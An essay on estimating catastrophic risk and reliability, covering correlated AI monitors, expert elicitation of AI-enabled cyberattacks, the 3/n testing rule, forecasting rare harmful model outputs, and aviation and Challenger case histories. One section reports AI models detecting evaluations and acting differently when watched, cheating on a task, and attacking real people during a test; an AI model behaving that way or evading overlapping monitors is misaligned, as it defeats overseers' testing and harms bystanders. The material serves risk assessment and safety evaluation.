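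An AI developer can make the same mistake with monitors. It might use one model to screen users' questions, another to read the main model's reasoning, and a third to check the answers. If all three come from the same base model, with similar training data, a disguise that fools one may well fool the others. SaferAI's work using a language model to stand in for human experts provides indirect evidence for this. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) gave one model five professional identities, such as a malware specialist and an intelligence analyst, and the five sets of answers were closer together than those of human experts. The five may have agreed for good reasons, but the finding is also consistent with a new job title doing little to change how a model reasons.

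A developer can measure shared misses by giving all the monitors the same attacks and counting those that get past every one. At a joint rate of 5 in 10,000, it would take about 20,000 attacks to find ten shared misses, and the result would hold only for the kinds of attack in the sample. Using models from different companies, or a monitor that works on different evidence, should reduce shared misses. Downer also warns about the part that manages the safeguards. Software has to collect the monitors' verdicts and block the answer, and if that software fails, it does not matter how many monitors there are.

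### When the argument itself may be wrong

Independence is one of many assumptions that can turn out to be false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a general correction. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they give the probability on the condition that their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The probability that a decision maker needs is

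P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The estimated probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of 10⁻⁹. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken, so calculating that figure more carefully would barely change the estimate.

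Experts' work is probably flawed more often than 1 time in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide possible errors into errors of theory, model and calculation. Even calculation is unreliable. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, though lives depend on them, and NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

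When the estimated probability is moderate, a flaw in the estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as higher. But when the estimate is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so correcting nearly any error would raise it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme case of a physicist who put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small means little more than that the disaster is impossible if the analysis is right.

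The remedy is to add a second argument that does not depend on the first. For the collider, physicists argued from theory that any tiny black hole would evaporate, and from astronomy that cosmic rays have struck dense stars at similar energies for billions of years without destroying them. Both arguments would have to be wrong for the danger to be real. As with generators, the second argument helps only to the extent that it does not share a weakness with the first.

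The formula's own weakness is that P(X|not A) is usually a guess. If the reader in the example thought the catastrophe had only a one in a million chance even if the argument were flawed, the corrected figure would be two in a billion. The correction is more useful when one can identify the likely flaw. For example, a developer might claim a one in a million chance that a dangerous case gets past three monitors, and be 90% sure that the monitors' misses are independent. If the alternative is the 5% overlap above, the chance is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0005, or about 1 in 20,000. That is about 50 times the claimed figure, so the developer's best use of the next month is to test for overlap.

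### How analysts now estimate AI risk

Nuclear analysts can look up how often a valve sticks, but most AI scenarios have no such record, so analysts rely on structured expert elicitation, a set procedure for asking specialists for probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines it with the nuclear tools. The method is to choose a scenario, break it into steps, estimate the harm without AI, and then ask experts how each figure would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability. SaferAI has used this method to build nine risk models of cyberattacks.

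One of the nine concerns ransomware. A gang of about ten people breaks into a small company, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands payment. The estimates without AI are:

| Quantity | Low (5%) | Most likely | High (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack, averaged over victims who pay and who refuse | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
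| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

To succeed, the gang must complete nine uncertain steps, such as getting in (60%), running its software (50%) and stealing the data (85%). Multiplying the nine probabilities gives a 6.4% chance of success. Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 = 128 successful attacks a year. At $815,000 each, they would cause about $104 million in damage a year. This is only a rough central estimate, and the average from a full simulation would be larger because the high values lie much further from the middle than the low ones do. Small errors in the step probabilities also compound, so if each true probability is a tenth higher than its estimate, the success rate is about 15%.

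To account for AI, the SaferAI team uses a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. In this one, the number of gangs, the chance of each step and the damage depend on a model's score on tests of hacking skill. An analyst enters a score and gets a new range for the yearly harm. How much such a score shows about a model's abilities is a separate problem.

To get the numbers behind the arrows, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom took part. For each quantity and each level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, and answered again. A single scenario required up to 50 sets of estimates from each person, took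 eight weeks and cost $10,000. Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so a pessimist's high estimates don't cancel out against an optimist's low ones.

The exercise also showed how unreliable this evidence can be. Experts whose guesses were far from the group's should have given wider ranges, but some gave ranges that were hardly wider. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value. The experts differed most over quantities that, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit, such as the number of gangs.

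For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used the simulated experts. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Late-2025 AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to reduce the damage in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. This was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the very large losses that had raised the average.

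*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research centre GovAI, deals with a rarer and larger event, an attack by a worm, which is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. The paper breaks the risk into attackers' ability, their willingness and the resulting damage. The main bottleneck it identifies is finding a flaw in widely used software that lets the worm spread without anyone clicking on anything. GovAI asked a small group of security experts and strong forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to find and exploit such flaws. In this scenario, their median probability of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. They disagreed about what AI companies should do in response.

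Other researchers ask experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe directly, without estimating each step that could lead to it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 AI experts. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the same estimate can cover very different events. The estimates are also hard to combine, because the total depends on how the risks are related. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period would be 85%. If they all depended on the same underlying event, it could be as low as 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major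 Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, collects forecasts under specified scenarios of AI progress, which partly isolates the risk that faster progress would add.

It is unclear whether experts should estimate the total harm directly or estimate its parts separately. In the discussion below SaferAI's post, one reader argued that experts who see a full description of a new model would do better to estimate the yearly damage directly. They can then account for attackers multiplying if an attack becomes very profitable, and for companies improving their defences if they lose too much money. SaferAI's models instead treat the quantities as independent and hold defences constant. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad one may be imagining different scenarios. It also conceded that errors in combining the narrow answers might outweigh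 the gain, and that it had not yet tested the models against real incidents. The reader's objection is strong for estimates of total damage, but a breakdown is still the better guide to which step a defender should make harder. SaferAI would like to use direct estimates to check its totals.

### False precision

A figure such as "$104 million a year" depends on the analysts' judgment, even though it looks like a measurement. The ransomware model uses 200 as the most likely number of attempts per gang. The analysts had estimates of 150, 350 and 400, and chose a number nearer to the lowest because they trusted that estimate most. They got the 350 by assuming a 10% success rate, since nobody publishes the number of failed attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Managers and ministers may use them anyway, and a developer who wants to release a model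 may adjust the uncertain inputs until the answer is acceptable.

The usual reply is that a decision implies an estimate even if nobody writes it down. If a developer refuses, because of the cost, to spend $20 million a year on a safeguard that would halve the ransomware damage its model adds, it acts as though that damage were below $40 million a year, or as though other people's losses counted for less than its own. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the fatal launch in 1986 without large statistical trials to support them. When doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have only rough, disputed probabilities from experts to work with.

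Writing estimates as numbers also makes them easier to correct. If an analyst predicts that AI will increase cybercrime tenfold and losses stay flat, the model was wrong, whereas almost any result would fit a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase it. In one check, SaferAI sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly altering three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This was a small test with one person, but it would have been impossible without numerical estimates.

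The reply justifies giving numerical estimates, but not precise ones. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer explains that industrial companies with hundreds of risks to compare often round each probability to the nearest power of ten. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published even a rough estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

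Some conclusions hold even when a model's inputs are very poor. In the ransomware model, a defence that halves the success rate of any one step also halves the expected damage, whether there are 10 gangs or 40, as long as the gangs do not respond by attacking more often. A company can therefore use the model with some confidence to choose between two defences, even if the estimate of total damage is wrong by a factor of ten, but a regulator cannot use such an inaccurate estimate to judge whether the total is low enough.

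## What testing before release can and cannot show

Developers can replace some of these disputed estimates with measurements by running a system many times before release and counting the failures. For catastrophic failures, the final count is usually zero, because a developer who sees a failure will fix the cause and test again. How much a zero proves depends on the number of tests and on whether they are independent and representative. Tests are independent if one result does not change the chance of failure in the next, and representative if they resemble real use in every way that affects failure.

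### The 3/n rule

If a system fails in a share *p* of its uses, it passes one test with probability 1 − p and passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When *p* is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually rule out any *p* that would need luck of less than 5%, so the largest failure rate they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

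p ≈ 3/n

If a developer tests a model 100,000 times without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At a billion uses a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. Lowering that upper limit to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure. A single failure in n tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

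The 95% describes the testing procedure. A system worse than the limit would have failed at least once in 95% of such test runs. This does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being better than the limit. That chance also depends on how good the system was likely to be before testing.

### Ultra-high reliability

By the same rule, showing that an airliner's critical system meets the limit of one failure per billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one system. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years, and the engineers could not change the design in the meantime.

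Two papers from 1993 examined whether very low failure rates could be demonstrated without an impractical amount of testing. One, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered models that extrapolate the trend in a program's failure rate as engineers find and fix faults, and found that these still need far too much testing. It also considered having separate teams write versions of the same program, then multiplying the versions' failure rates to estimate how often all would fail together. That calculation works only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low rates.

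Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a person should believe after watching a system run for T hours without failing. For someone who starts with no view of the failure rate, the chance that it runs another t hours without failing is

T / (T + t)

Testers must watch a system run for a billion hours without failure before they can give it an even chance of running a billion more. After only 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a billion more is about one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as experience with similar products and formal proofs, and judged that it could not close a gap this large.

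Systems that make many decisions an hour need an even lower error rate per decision. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) considers a classifier that processes ten images a second. To fail no more than once in a thousand hours, the most lenient numerical target in aviation, it could make at most one mistake in 36 million images. The best image classifiers of the time were wrong more than once in a hundred, so a short test was enough to show that they missed this target.

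### Adding other evidence

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test record shows. For example, a self-driving car may have a simple backup that brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can verify that backup by conventional methods. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. When the tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, which assessors often choose for convenience.

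Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is 100 times safer than a human driver". The method then assumes the worst about the remaining 10%. With a clean record, the worst case is a car just over the acceptable limit, because it is too dangerous to approve but still passes most tests. For low failure rates, the result is approximately

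final odds = prior odds × e^(n(p − ε))

Here *n* is the number of miles driven without a fatal accident, *p* is the limit the company wants to demonstrate, and *ε* is the better rate its engineers aimed for. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013, so the 3/n rule requires 275 million miles without one to show that a car is as safe as those drivers. A final confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts 90% confident, at odds of 9 to 1, needs to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles. One who starts 10% confident needs to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. An assessor who starts at about even odds needs about the same number of miles as the 3/n rule requires.

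By the same formula, testing adds little support to a claim of one failure per billion uses. At most, 100,000 tests without a failure multiply the odds that the claim is true by e^0.0001, or 1.0001. To be 95% confident after the tests, an assessor must be at least 94.9995% confident before them. Nearly all the confidence has to come from knowledge of the design, which is scarce for a trained model because it has no blueprint.

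Updates weaken the evidence further. Suppose version A of the car has completed its 69 million clean miles and the company wants to release version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse, B needs no miles of its own. Zhao and colleagues calculate that B needs about 19 million miles at 99% certainty and 170 million at 80%, which is more than A needed. B can need more because A's record gives no reassurance if B is worse, and the assessor no longer has the strong starting belief about the design that reduced the miles A needed. AI developers face this problem constantly because they often release new versions within months.

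The calculations above also assume that tests are independent. A car may make several mistakes in a row in a sudden storm, so a long run without mistakes may only mean that it has not yet driven through one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if an assessor doubts independence and starts with too little confidence in the system, even favourable results eventually reduce that confidence.

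For language models, dependence between tests often comes from rewording the same request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a set of 7,725 queries, made up of 309 requests in 25 wordings each. If a model passed them all, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 0.04%. But if all the wordings of a request pass or fail together, the set contains only 309 independent tests, and the limit is about 1%.

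### The problem of relevance

Philosophers use "the problem of relevance" to mean the question of whether a test resembles real use in the ways that matter. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) illustrates it with tests of whether a jet engine can survive hitting birds. Engineers run the engine at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones lose moisture, but specialists still argue about which species to use, how many birds to fire and how fast. Birds also fly in flocks, so a test on one engine cannot show whether a flock would stop all of an aircraft's engines.

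Any list of the differences between tests and real use may be incomplete. The De Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, passed its pressurisation tests, but two were lost in 1953 and 1954 after cracks formed at the corners of the windows. A slightly unrealistic test is good enough for most products, but Downer argues that a claim of one failure in a billion hours needs almost perfect tests, because a small mismatch with real use can matter more than the tiny risk under study. Airliners do turn out to be about as reliable as predicted, but Downer attributes this to experience rather than the tests.

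The mix of test cases can change an AI system's measured accuracy. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the program's true accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers could have corrected their results if they had known that ratio.

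Developers of general-purpose models seldom know the equivalent ratio, and for rare failures the error can be much larger. A model might fail every time it receives a certain unusual kind of file, which appears in one request in 100,000. A test set without such files would not reveal this failure, however large the set was. At a billion uses a day, the model would fail this way 10,000 times a day.

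One remedy is to draw test queries from real or realistic conversations, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this simulation loses resolution when events are rare enough. Realistic queries make the sample more representative but not larger, so the 3/n limit still applies.

Tests of the finished model can also come too late, because companies often use their models internally long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development.

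### Forecasting from the worst queries

Counting failures also discards information. A single refusal of a dangerous request looks the same whether the model had a one in ten chance of answering or one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this chance directly, as the "elicitation probability" of each query. They could often do so without waiting for a failure, because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in a particular harmful sentence gives the chance that the model will produce it, however small.

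Most of the danger tends to come from the few worst queries, and a large release will include worse ones than a small test. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods, describes how the largest values grow with the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues apply it in three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as *p* rises.
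2. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b, where Q(n) is the score that only one query in *n* reaches.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

If the line holds, the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, so the worst in 10,000 should have a chance of about 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹. Testing each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly produce no harmful answer. But if users send 100,000 queries after release, the user who sends the worst one would probably have about a one in ten chance of getting a harmful answer.

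To check the method, the team had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with results on much larger sets. They also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model and used multiple-choice questions to test whether any of them led it to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

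| Forecast | Typical error, extreme value method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of a specific harmful answer from any query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries likely to produce a key harmful word (1,000 test queries) | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful answer in the whole release (1,000 test queries) | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |
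| Highest chance of a misaligned choice, where testing had found none above 50% | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.9 |

When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk in 86% of the misuse cases and 72% of the wider set of trials. The typical error in the wider set was a factor of 50, which suggests that the remaining forecasts were wrong by factors in the thousands, although the probabilities were mostly tiny. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller, more realistic trial, where the team sampled complete answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

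Within the range that Jones and colleagues could check, these results make the method much better than a count of zero failures. Their releases were at most about a thousand times larger than their tests. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a million, still using a line fitted through ten points. They expect the line to continue, but checking that would require generating billions of queries. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers or users who find new purposes for the model.

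Later work has refined the forecasts but kept that assumption. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* splits its queries at random and uses 30% of them to forecast the risk in the other 70%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives more precise probabilities for individual rare events, which could be used in the extrapolation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that a few new tasks give a better forecast of their worst behaviour on many. It also splits its training tasks at random. A random split ensures that the two groups match, but nothing ensures that what the public asks of a model will match what it was tested on.

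### When the model suspects a test

Unlike an engine in a bird-strike test, a language model can pick up signs that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for the previous model.

In the worst case, a model never fails when it suspects that it is being tested, and it rarely suspects this in real use. If it recognises 80% of tests, then only 20,000 of 100,000 tests without a failure are evidence about real use. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 20,000. At a billion uses a day, that allows 150,000 failures a day instead of 30,000. Even this limit assumes that the 20,000 unrecognised tests are typical of real use. Running more tests of the same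 kind would lower the limit only slowly, because four in every five would add no evidence.

The true effect may be much smaller, because a model can consider that it is in a test and still act as it otherwise would. There is some evidence that behaviour does change. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that added one line to a task with an easy way to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results, which come from a single task, very tentative.

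In 43% of transcripts from its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the measured failure rate. Testers also cannot solve the problem by discarding the tests in which a model mentions its suspicion, because a model may suspect a test without saying so. In the UK AISI results that IAPS cites, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

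A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real. Good behaviour deserves less weight, since the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test.

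Testers can try to make tests harder to distinguish from deployment. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. They separately measured whether the models could tell tests from deployment. This matters because a test that looks realistic to people may still be obvious to a model.

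### What testing is still good for

Testing is a good way to find faults. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, 100,000 independent and representative tests have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing the problem. Testers who only want to find faults don't need representative tests and can search for the queries most likely to cause trouble. Such a search shows how a model can fail but not how often it will. Jones and colleagues add that it can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others because the search covers the wrong queries.

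Tests can also rule out high failure rates with relatively few runs. If the health charity's agent completes 3,000 independent and realistic runs without making a false booking, the charity can be 95% confident that the agent makes false bookings in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 runs. That may be good enough when a clinic can cancel a false booking with a phone call. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, 3,000 runs without a failure would be only a small part of the case for releasing it.

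Finally, developers can run two versions of a model on the same tests. Even unrepresentative tests can show that the new version does worse on those tasks, which is reason enough to investigate before release. Measuring an improvement is harder if only one version reacts to being tested. In peralice's experiment, without the line about a benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 40% less often than its predecessor; with the line, it cheated 87% less often.

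## What experienced judgement adds and where it fails

Calculation and testing fall well short of proving a very low failure rate, so part of the confidence in any critical system comes from people who know it well. Much of what they know is never written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how.

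The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in technical work. In the early 1970s he followed British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. No laboratory succeeded from written sources alone, and those that got a laser working had been in contact with people who had already built one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins gave several reasons why knowledge stays unspoken. Sometimes an expert doesn't realise that other people don't know something, and a good interviewer can draw it out. But bodily skill, such as balancing a bicycle, takes practice, and a community's sense of what is normal comes only from taking part in its work.

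Formal assessments rely on tacit knowledge wherever the written method gives no instruction. To choose scenarios, analysts need someone who knows how people really use the equipment, just as the health charity needed someone who knew that booking sites reserve slots. A regulator who accepts an old design's record as evidence for a new one has to judge that the two designs are alike. An operator has to sense that a reading is odd before starting any procedure for odd readings.

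### The aviation paradox

Judging likeness is central to Downer's explanation of why airliners are so safe. The argument starts from a puzzle:

1. Before an airliner carries passengers, regulators want assurance that each critical system meets the limit of one failure per billion hours.
2. There is no service record yet, so they test the parts and combine the results in models.
3. Because of the problem of relevance, tests and models cannot establish a rate that low.
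4. Nobody should therefore be able to predict such reliability. Nobody should be able to achieve it either, since designers find weaknesses with the same tests and models.
5. Yet after thousands of near-identical aircraft have flown for years, their record agrees with the predictions.

The last step needs some care, because no single system has flown the three billion failure-free hours that the 3/n rule requires. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts just under two billion hours since 1959 across all the jets it covers.

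Accident records can be used to check the total for all systems together. European certification guidance allows about one catastrophic system failure per ten million flight hours. It assumes a hundred possible failures, so each is allowed one per billion hours. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004) lists 136 aircraft destroyed from 1994 to 2003 for which investigators had named a primary cause. In 19 cases the cause was the aircraft itself. Airliners flew roughly 280 million hours in those years, which gives about one such loss per 15 million hours, or one per 11 million if the aircraft caused the same share of the unexplained losses. On this rough check, Downer is right that the predictions hold.

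Downer argues that regulators rely on the record of earlier aircraft, rather than on the process their paperwork describes. They judge whether the design changes are too small to make that record irrelevant, and if so, assume that the new aircraft will perform about as well. This is possible because the service record contains rare events that no test would have produced, and because designs are stable enough to keep that record relevant to new aircraft. Manufacturers put composite materials and electronic flight controls into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades, although both promised large fuel savings.

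The third is "recursive practice", a term Downer takes from the historian Edward Constant for learning from each failure and refining the design. Investigators may search the ocean floor for years to find one cause. What they learn is often very specific, such as how metal fatigues around one arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air, and it may be useless for a different design. Recursive practice makes the next aircraft safer, whereas prediction requires only a good record and a similar aircraft.

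### Concorde and the reactors

The supersonic airliner Concorde broke with the standard design. It needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that tilted so the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service. Concorde had one fatal crash in 27 years, near Paris in July 2000, and many people remember it as very safe. Downer objects that it flew relatively little, making about 50,000 flights while the Boeing 737 made 232 million.

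Neither figure agrees with Boeing's data. The 2004 summary lists one Concorde loss, at a rate of 11.36 per million departures, which implies about 88,000 flights. The 737's losses and rates imply about 100 million flights by the end of 2003, not counting those of the newest models, which had not yet had a loss. The comparison still holds with Boeing's figures, since the 737-300, -400 and -500 had 0.37 losses per million departures, about a thirtieth of Concorde's rate.

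One crash is still weak evidence. The chance of at least one loss in 88,000 flights would have been about 3% if Concorde had been as safe as those 737s, and about 19% if it had been as safe as the DC-10, a conventional airliner of the same decade with 2.45 losses per million departures. Concorde was probably less safe than the safest conventional jets, but its record can't show that it was less safe than the ordinary jets of its own generation.

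Downer concludes that nuclear regulators cannot do what aviation regulators do. Only about 400 reactors were working in 2011. They were of several types and generations, and builders had adapted each one to its site. Downer adds that experts who dismiss Chernobyl and Fukushima as irrelevant to other designs should also dismiss the accident-free years at other plants. Nuclear regulators must therefore predict reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do. Downer wants governments to plan for meltdowns, study their consequences and reconsider building several reactors on one site.

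### Objections to Downer's account

Crediting stable designs for aviation's safety is "not the conventional view", as Hayes and Skogstad (2025) point out in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*. Others in the industry credit strict certification, a habit of compliance and backup systems. Aviation has relied on all of these alongside stable designs, so its record alone cannot separate their effects.

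Design stability is also loosely defined. Downer counts composite airframes as a cautious step, but acknowledges research in which many aviation engineers called them radical. If every change that turns out well counts as small, no evidence could refute the theory. A fair test would classify designs before anyone knew how they performed.

Stable designs explain only part of aviation's safety. Investigators blamed the flight crew for 62% of the losses with known causes in the 2004 summary, so training and cockpit procedures matter at least as much as the airframe. The contrast with nuclear power may also be overstated. The world's roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation are too few to confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, but they are nearly enough to test the US benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. Differences between reactors are a larger obstacle to that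 test than the shortage of operating experience.

Even if Downer is right, somebody still has to judge whether two designs are alike, and that judgement can be wrong. Boeing added a new automatic system to its 737 MAX and, according to Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) in *Unsafe at any AUC*, told regulators that the system's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Two crashes killed 346 people. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, argues that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for "light modifications" but can never fully define a light modification. Safety then depends on whether managers understand what they are deciding, and a company can lose that understanding even if its paperwork is in order.

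### Challenger

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the danger to a 1977 test, in which the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos, which a branch chief signed and sent to a superior in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo.

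Gas first eroded a ring in flight in November 1981. As the damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable. They justified this with an experiment in which a ring failed only when engineers cut it three times as deep as the erosion on a recent flight, which officials called "a safety factor of three". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, rejected this claim in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, because a safety factor is a margin for loads beyond the expected one, and the designers had expected no erosion at all. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has already failed.

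In 1985 the manager of the space shuttle's booster project placed a formal constraint on further launches because of problems with the O-rings, then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved launches didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

Forecasters expected about −3°C (26°F) for Challenger's launch on the morning of 28 January 1986. The coldest earlier launch had been at 12°C (53°F). Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had inspected the boosters from that flight and found blackened grease between the rubber rings that sealed a joint, a sign that gas had got past the first ring. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 12°C.

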